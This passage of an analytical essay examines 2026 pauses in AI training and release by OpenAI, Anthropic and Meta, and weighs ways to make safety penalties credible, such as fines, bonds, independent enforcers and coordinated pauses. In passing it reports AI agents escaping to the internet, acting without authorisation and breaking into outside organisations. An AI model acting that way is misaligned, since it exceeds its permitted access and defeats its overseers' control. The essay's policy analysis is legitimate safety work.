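| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security | Not known |
| By mid-September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Not known | Safety and security | Not known |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | "A real competitive cost"; no figure |
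| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Not known |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Six weeks of pretraining time |
| By late November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Until safeguards improve | Misuse | Not known |

### Rules, incidents and rivals

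A written rule played some part in OpenAI's August halts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's policy had committed it to pause once a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less direct. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while the company is still developing such a model, and it lets OpenAI's leaders reject the safeguards an internal group recommends. The rule therefore leads to a halt only if the leaders decide the safeguards aren't good enough yet.

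The dates also suggest that the rule wasn't the only reason OpenAI halted work. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but if the two-week pause was over when the company announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access immediately after the July attack.

In September, managers seem to have paused in response to an incident, without a rule that required them to. Eight days into that pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any training of this kind, a rule that would have applied to its own situation at the time.

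Anthropic's six-week delay is different because its policy no longer required a pause, and Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company raised its standard and then gave itself time to meet it. Still, the decision came after its models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year. Anthropic has also set a short halt in advance. Under an experimental rule described by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones.

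Rivals were close in every case for which we have information. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused in August, days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at no more than a few months. If a lead is 90 days, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up 12% of it, its two-week pause used up 16%, and Anthropic's six weeks would use up 47%. These figures are upper limits because no pause stopped all of a company's work.

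By the same measure, holding back the Mythos-class models for four months could have erased Anthropic's whole lead. Constantin quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The Mythos delay is therefore the best evidence in the table that a company will give up something valuable, although a company can still do research while it delays a release.

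### What the halts cost

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They wrote that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If this is accurate, OpenAI stopped without any assurance that its rivals would too, a step Anthropic had argued made little sense.

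However, the essay argues for shared standards, and a company that wants its rivals bound by them has a reason to emphasise how much it loses by being cautious. OpenAI gave no figure for its losses from the September pause. The pause also benefited the company. Teams of AI agents that OpenAI set to attack its own systems found unknown flaws that could have let a model reach the live internet. By then or soon afterwards, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape could have hurt the company more than losing 11 days did.

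OpenAI used its pauses to strengthen its safeguards. It has since built a system that can stop research work within a minute of an order, which should make future halts quicker. Some costs continue after a halt ends. OpenAI is still paying for the extra computing its new monitoring requires, and it won't pass that cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

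Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. Staff working on security aren't making the next model more capable, so moving them is a real sacrifice even if the delay itself turns out to matter little.

It is harder to establish whether the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. Some evidence for the delay also predates the essay, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than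 a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something.

Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is weak evidence of what the delay cost. The shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but investors had known about the delay for a month, and an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

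The delay is also small compared with how much the company has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks of every year, it would still be improving them about 1.8 times as fast as before.

Many people already doubted the companies' motives. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere in proposing new rules in September, but that the rules would also be good for Amodei's business. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

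This last suspicion is reasonable about a joint pause, but it doesn't fit a company that halts alone and lets its rivals catch up. Halting alone is therefore better evidence of sincerity than calling for everyone to halt. Outside checks would help, but Olson notes that critics also distrust the evaluators, because some have financial and personal ties to the companies. The evaluators also have limited access. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified the repairs.

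### How much should a halt change our minds?

Suppose there are two kinds of company. A committed company halts even when it loses more than it gains by halting, while a less committed one halts only when halting benefits it. We initially think a company is equally likely to be either kind, and then it halts. We assume that a committed company was certain to halt.

Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are committed and would all halt. If the 50 less committed companies would have made the same halt 80% of the time, 40 of them would have halted too. The chance that a company that halted is committed is then 50/90, or 56%, only slightly above the 50% we started with. If the less committed companies would have halted only 10% of the time, the chance is 50/55, or 91%.

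OpenAI's September pause looks closer to the 80% case. The company had just lost control of a model for the second time in about two months, and governments and journalists were watching. A company can also gain from looking careful, as in the models of reputation. Zuckerberg, for example, cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A less committed company would have had less reason to hold back the Mythos-class models for four months, so that halt should raise our estimate of the company's commitment more than OpenAI's pause does.

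Doubt about whether a halt was real lowers the estimate. Suppose a less committed company would really delay its training 10% of the time and announce an empty delay another 40% of the time. If outsiders can't tell the two apart, an announcement raises the estimate only to 67% (50/75). If an inspector confirmed that the delay was real, the estimate would rise to 91%.

Several halts may not be strong evidence either. Two independent halts of the 80% kind would raise the estimate to 61%. But if the same pressure caused both, and any company that made the first would also have made the second, the second adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 56%.

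We should also count the occasions when a company could have halted and didn't. Suppose that after a serious escape a committed company halts 95% of the time and a less committed one 80%. If we start out 50% confident that a company is committed, a halt raises that to 54%, while a failure to halt lowers it to 20%. Outsiders often don't hear about these failures. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. California is suing OpenAI over its 80 losses of control, and the attorney general also accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has announced only a handful of halts, but many of the 80 incidents may have been too minor to justify one.

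### Would they halt if it lost them the lead?

One reading of this record is that it refutes the claim that companies never make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice while a close rival carried on, and Anthropic gave up months of sales and moved some of its best engineers. The other reading is that most of the halts were short, followed public incidents, and ended once the company had fixed a particular fault, so they are little evidence of whether a company would halt if that handed the lead to a rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

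The two readings are compatible if companies differ in how large a net cost they will accept. Suppose a company is equally likely to accept no net cost from a halt, a net cost of up to 5, or one of up to 20. If it makes a halt with a net cost of 2, we can rule out the first possibility. The chance that it would also make a halt with a net cost of 18 then rises from a third to a half, which is above the 40% needed to deter a team in the release example.

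But if the halt had no net cost, because another public escape would have hurt the company more, any company would have made it. The chance of an expensive halt then stays at a third, and the team skips the tests. The lesson of the September pause for a team inside OpenAI therefore depends on whether the "real competitive cost" was larger than the damage the pause prevented. OpenAI's managers can judge this better than anyone outside the company.

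No company in the table is known to have lost its lead because of a halt, but Anthropic may soon face a decision that could have that result. According to WSOC-TV, Amodei said the company would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. With a three-month lead and a rival training at full speed, Anthropic would lose another third of that lead with each extra month. A less committed company would probably find in January that it was satisfied, so an extension would be much stronger evidence of commitment than the original six-week delay. If Anthropic resumes on schedule, we will learn little from it, because a committed company that had met its new standard would do the same.

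## What can make a costly threat credible?

Outsiders can only guess how large a loss a company or regulator would accept to carry out a threat. But lawmakers, boards and rivals can sometimes reduce that loss, or give the decision to someone who wouldn't bear it. In the release example, the enforcer loses 3 from a halt, which prevents a loss of 1. A remedy has to reduce the loss from a halt, increase the loss it prevents, make leniency worse than -6 for the enforcer, or change who decides.

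### Smaller penalties

The halt's penalty of 10 did not deter the firm because the enforcer would not have imposed it. Suppose the enforcer instead uses a fine of 5 that costs only 0.5 to impose. The fine comes with an order to fix the fault, so it still averts 1 unit of harm. After a violation, fining gives the firm 4 - 5 = -1 and the enforcer -6 - 0.5 + 1 = -5.5. The enforcer prefers this to the -6 it would get by doing nothing, so the firm expects the fine and complies.

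However, a smaller penalty leaves less room for error. A firm that gains 4 by breaking the rule would comply under a penalty of 10 if it expected at least a 40% chance of enforcement, but under a penalty of 5 the chance must be at least 80%. If the firm's gain rises above 5, the smaller penalty won't deter it even if enforcement is certain.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an agency with only a drastic sanction, such as revoking a licence, can rarely use it, because the public won't accept it for ordinary offences. They recommended a pyramid of sanctions. The agency starts at the bottom with persuasion and warnings, and if the firm doesn't respond, it moves up through fines and criminal charges to suspending or revoking the licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, which reserved plant closures for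 extreme polluters, had the problem they described. The American paper mills responded to fines but not to warnings, so they are better evidence for the middle of the pyramid than for the bottom.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating step by step may be too slow when the risk is catastrophic, and that an agency may lack the money or political support to escalate. A ladder can also let each firm break the rule once without a penalty. If the first offence brings only a warning, the firm keeps its gain of 4, and it may need only one release.

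The steps also depend on each other. Suppose a firm refuses to pay the fine of 5 and the enforcer can respond only with the original halt. The halt would leave the enforcer 2 worse off, so the enforcer doesn't order it, and the firm never pays. Fines work better where a court can take the money without stopping the business.

### Bonds

A bond penalizes the enforcer for leniency. If the enforcer forfeits more than 2 whenever it lets a violation pass, it will order the halt. For example, a company could deposit money with a trustee, or an official could put their job at risk.

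*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They would forfeit bonds or insurance if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared was met. A company might declare triggers that it never expects to meet, so the authority would also score the plans and reward good ones, for instance with access to public computing.

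There is some evidence that bonds change behaviour. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The bank had no reason to waive the penalty for those who failed. Only 11% accepted the account, but offering it raised the pass rate among everyone offered it by about 3 percentage points.

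A 1989 law allowed New Zealand's government to dismiss the governor of its central bank for missing an agreed inflation target. Inflation went above the permitted range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and in December 1996 a new government widened the range. Inflation was still far lower than in the 1980s, so the arrangement may have helped even though the government did not dismiss Brash.

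Whoever receives the bond may also undermine it. Suppose the enforcer has staked 3, which would go to a rival company. After a violation, the rival offers to accept 1 instead of 3 if the enforcer lets the release go ahead. The enforcer then ends up with -7 instead of the -8 it would get by halting, and the rival gets 1 instead of nothing. Both gain, so the firm can expect them to make this deal. The money should therefore go to someone who can't bargain or who wants the halt.

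### Choosing an enforcer who minds the harm more

The people who appoint the enforcer can make the threat credible without changing the loss from a halt, by choosing someone who cares more about the harm. An enforcer who gives averted harm at least three times the usual weight will value the 1 unit of averted harm at 3 or more, and so will be willing to accept the loss of 3.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed this for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government tempted to create inflation can gain by appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Rogoff added that this dislike should have a limit, because a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to shocks that call for some of it. Similarly, in the release example, an enforcer who weighted harm 30 times as heavily would accept a loss of 3 to avert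 a harm as small as 0.1.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The correlation doesn't establish that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation.

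*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors in the United States, who take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule and apply the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a stricter rating might hurt. How strictly a rule is enforced can therefore depend heavily on who enforces it, even when the rule and the firm stay the same.

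Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei's plan would give them offices, badges and company laptops. This makes violations easier to detect, but the company still decides whether to halt. The evaluators may also depend on the company for money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, so Accenture has about $200 million a year to lose. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

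A government agency could halt a release without the company's consent, but it could also abuse that power. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that an administration could shut down models because it disliked their output or their owner. Such abuse would also weaken the threat, which works only if firms that comply are left alone. Cato wants a judge to review any shutdown, and praises the clear threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A narrow threshold limits abuse but also keeps the agency from using this power against lesser dangers.

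Governments can undo delegation by replacing the enforcer. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty.

### Automatic penalties, courts and private lawsuits

An automatic penalty removes the enforcer's option of doing nothing and getting a payoff of -6. For example, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during a panic whether a halt was worthwhile. OpenAI's system for stopping research within a minute could similarly respond to an alarm without waiting for a manager.

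Automatic penalties can take effect even when hardly anyone wants them. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled broad spending cuts that it hoped would be unpleasant enough to force the two parties to agree on a better plan. They failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013 because stopping them would have required a new law. Congress then passed a law softening the cuts before the end of that year. An automatic rule also applies to accidents and emergencies, which is the usual drawback of giving up flexibility.

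Another way to change the default is to require permission before a release, so that the model stays off the market if the enforcer does nothing. A refusal is also worth its cost of 3 because it averts all 6 units of harm, as a committee's halt before a launch does. But if officials approve almost every application because refusing is troublesome, the firm has little reason to run the tests.

Private lawsuits let people who may gain from a penalty decide whether to enforce the rule. Suppose a customer harmed by the release can sue for 5, at a cost of 1, with a 50% chance of winning. Suing is worth 1.5 to her, whatever the regulator prefers. The firm expects to lose 2.5 to her, less than its gain of 4, but two such customers would be enough to deter it. The US False Claims Act similarly lets private people sue companies that defraud the government, and these people usually receive 15% to 30%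 of the money recovered. In the year to September 2024, their suits produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the act.

Amodei wants any federal AI law to leave existing liability in place. He writes that a company should remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if it complied with the safety rules, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval. Both think liability isn't enough by itself. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company can't pay more than its assets are worth. If a release has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage and the company is worth 100, its expected payment is at most 1, although the expected damage is 10.

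The parties can also settle, and lawmakers can take away the right to sue. After American cities sued gun makers over shootings, Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocked most such cases.

### Halts that bind rivals too

A company that halts alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Suppose these losses account for 2.5 of the halt's cost of 3. A halt that binds every rival then costs only 0.5, so the enforcer gets -5.5 by ordering it and -6 by letting the release pass. Such a halt may also avert more than 1 unit of harm, because no rival will cause the same harm instead. But customers can't switch to a rival, so their complaints may add to the cost.

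Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme. The first relies on public pressure, the second on an agreement between developers, and the third on a single auditor that tests every member's models. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and regulators can fine companies that disobey.

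Only the last version has an enforcer that doesn't depend on the companies' consent. An agreement can still work if companies sue each other for breaking it. A company that has paused would have good reason to sue a rival that hasn't, but it must first find out that the rival didn't pause. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers agree on a pause, and conceded that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*.

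With the numbers above, two companies that halt together are each 0.5 better off than if neither had halted. A company that secretly carries on while the other halts gains the 2.5 that the other loses. Cheating is therefore worth 2 more than halting, and a penalty has to exceed 2 to prevent it. If outsiders would notice only one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed 10. If the only penalty is that the two companies never halt together again, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, because it has to value 0.5 in every later period at least as much as 2 now.

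An arms-control treaty can avoid the problem by banning only what others can see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were harder to detect from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but the article argues that there is no similar way to measure how fast AI systems improve their successors. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

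### What models of the AI race assume about punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of teams. A team that takes precautions pays for them and moves more slowly. In the main example, a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but carelessness spreads because teams copy the most successful ones.

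In the model, teams can agree before the race to be careful, and the other team or an outside institution sanctions only those that break the agreement. This makes teams in the dilemma zone safer than punishment alone does, and it leaves teams free to take risks that benefit everyone. But a team that punishes its partner also slows itself down, so some teams keep their own promises and never punish others. The teams that do punish follow a fixed strategy rather than deciding after each breach whether punishment is worth it, so we can't infer from the model whether a real company would accept the loss.

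In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) analyzes when two competing companies would release an AI model. The model improves with time, but the company that releases earlier gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's numerical example, competition leads both companies to release at time 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, because each company still wants to release before the other. A minimum quality standard delays release to 2.64, and voluntary commitments come close, at 2.40.

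The commitments work so well because Qi assumes that any breach is visible to others and triggers punishment. Without those assumptions, the companies ignore their promises and release at 0.38. The standard similarly depends on someone keeping a finished model off the market. Qi also assumes that a more developed model does less harm, but the escapes of 2026 caused alarm because the models had become so capable.

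In Qi's model, a compulsory delay is worse than no rule if companies must stop improving a model once they submit it for review, because they submit it earlier to keep their place in the queue. If the delay is half as long as the original development time, they release on the same date as before, but the quality of what they release is about 45% lower. The delay doesn't cause this loss of quality if companies can keep working on the model while they wait.

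*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) suggests a penalty that needs no government. A broker would arrange deals between AI companies to share data and computing power, charge a fee to pay for safety research, and exclude companies that bypassed it. Exclusion would hurt a company that expected to make many more deals. But the broker would also lose that company's fees, so it might prefer to forgive a large customer.

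### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combined several of these remedies. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Agreements with rival states such as China would follow. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation of all leading American developers "the most effective method of pacing", because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. Governments would then enforce the rules at home. Between states, each government would have to decide whether to punish the other, even though doing so would hurt it too.

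Without a new law, an agreement among companies might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, could treat such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raises the same concern, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies share it. In the release example, a shared halt leaves the enforcer only 0.5 better off, so an expected legal bill above 0.5 would prevent it. A court is also unlikely to enforce an illegal contract, which would remove the penalty for cheating.

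Amodei therefore asked for a waiver from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to the essay that a small group of companies cannot write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", the Los Angeles Times reports. Gomez has a commercial interest, as Amodei does, but his objection is sound. Companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also slow down to save money, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. That risk would be smaller if a public body set the limits.

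In November Amodei proposed that the government do more of the enforcement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main measures. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself. Qi's objection to delays may not apply, since the proposal restricts how companies use a model and need not stop them from improving its safeguards.

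These measures would bind rivals and let the government act before most of the harm occurs, so they change both the 3 and the 1. Mowshowitz doubts that the assessments and audits would have "teeth", because a company determined to satisfy the letter of the rules could do so. Their effect would depend largely on who decided that a report was inadequate and what happened next. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would be easiest for the government to enforce early, before customers and investors depended on a forbidden system.

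In November, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds that no company would cross without first proving that its safeguards were adequate. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own published scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not say where the first limit should be.

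OpenAI also did not name an enforcer. Pachocki wants companies to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, which would help them detect a breach. But rivals with no power to punish could only publish what they found or abandon the limit themselves. Abandoning it would hurt everyone the limit was meant to protect.

Congress could provide an enforcer, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects resistance from the White House. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of the votes in each house.

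### Do these remedies only move the problem?

The people who set up an agency, bond or automatic rule can usually change it. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). Economists had proposed contracts that would penalise central bankers for inflation, but McCallum pointed out that the government would have to enforce them. If the government wanted inflation when the time came, it would have no reason to enforce the penalty. The contracts moved the problem of time inconsistency from the bank to the government.

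The release example has the same difficulty. Suppose lawmakers with the same payoffs as the original enforcer create an agency that is sure to order the halt. After a violation, the halt will leave them 2 worse off. If overruling the agency would harm them less than that, they will overrule it, and a firm that foresees this will violate the rule.

Experience with central banks partly supports McCallum. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

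The objection is strongest when reversal is quick, private and easy. A remedy can help without being permanent if reversing it would cost more than it gains, and delay alone can remove much of that gain. Suppose the net cost of 2 builds up evenly over a four-month halt, and changing the law takes three months. Lawmakers can then save only 0.5 by changing the law, so they leave the agency alone if the change would cost them more than that. A company could similarly promise to publish any change to its safety policy 90 days before it takes effect. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it.

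Lawmakers also have less reason to back down when they must do so for every firm. If they can excuse a single firm, they may save 2 and hope that others don't notice, but if they can only repeal the rule, they save 2 now and may lose 6 from every later violation. Public votes and written reasons have a similar effect, because other firms learn from them what to expect. Requiring several bodies to agree also makes a rule harder to reverse. For example, the presidential veto that may block an AI law in 2027 would later make it harder for Congress to repeal one.

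It should be possible to reverse a halt, because some halts are mistakes. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) describes an arrangement in which the government can overrule a strict central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker follows his own preferences in ordinary times and gives way just enough in a crisis to avoid being overruled. An agency that regulates AI might behave in the same way if lawmakers could overrule it only through a public vote.

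Breaking a commitment can become attractive if circumstances change, even when it carries a penalty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of other states. They warn that the people in charge may change, or change their aims, and that AI may raise the gains from breaking a promise far above any penalty agreed earlier. A bond of 3 is enough when a halt has a net cost of 2, but not when the net cost has grown to 18. Linking the bond to a company's revenue would help it grow with that cost.

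McCallum thought a central bank could recognise that repeated inflation surprises would be self-defeating and decline to create them. An enforcer that expects many more cases can reason the same way about letting violations go. A law or bond then only has to offset the part of the loss from enforcing that the enforcer's concern for future cases doesn't.

To judge a proposed threat, it helps to ask what carrying it out would cost the enforcer when a violation occurs, who would decide whether to do it, who could reverse that decision, and what the enforcer could do instead if the full penalty were too costly. The table applies these questions to the main proposals.

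| Threat | Cost on the day | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Lesser step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's promise to halt its own model | High, including ground lost to rivals | Its board or safety committee | The company itself | Limit access to the model |
| The same promise backed by a bond | As high, but leniency forfeits the bond | The company, with a trustee who collects | The company and the trustee, if they can bargain | Forfeit part of the bond |
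| A moderate fine | Low | An agency or a court | Lawmakers, or the agency through a settlement | A warning, which may not deter |
| Amodei's proposed power to block models | Lower before release than after it | The federal government | The president through appointments, Congress through a new law | A waiting period or a limited release |
| A private lawsuit | Low for a plaintiff who expects to win | The plaintiff, then a court | The parties by settling, lawmakers by granting immunity | Court-ordered changes |
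| A joint pause by agreement, as in Alaga and Schuett | Low if all pause, high if one carries on | The companies, perhaps with a shared auditor | Any company that leaves | Pause only the riskiest work |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Low if all comply, high if one carries on | Nobody named | Any company that stops complying | Publish test results |
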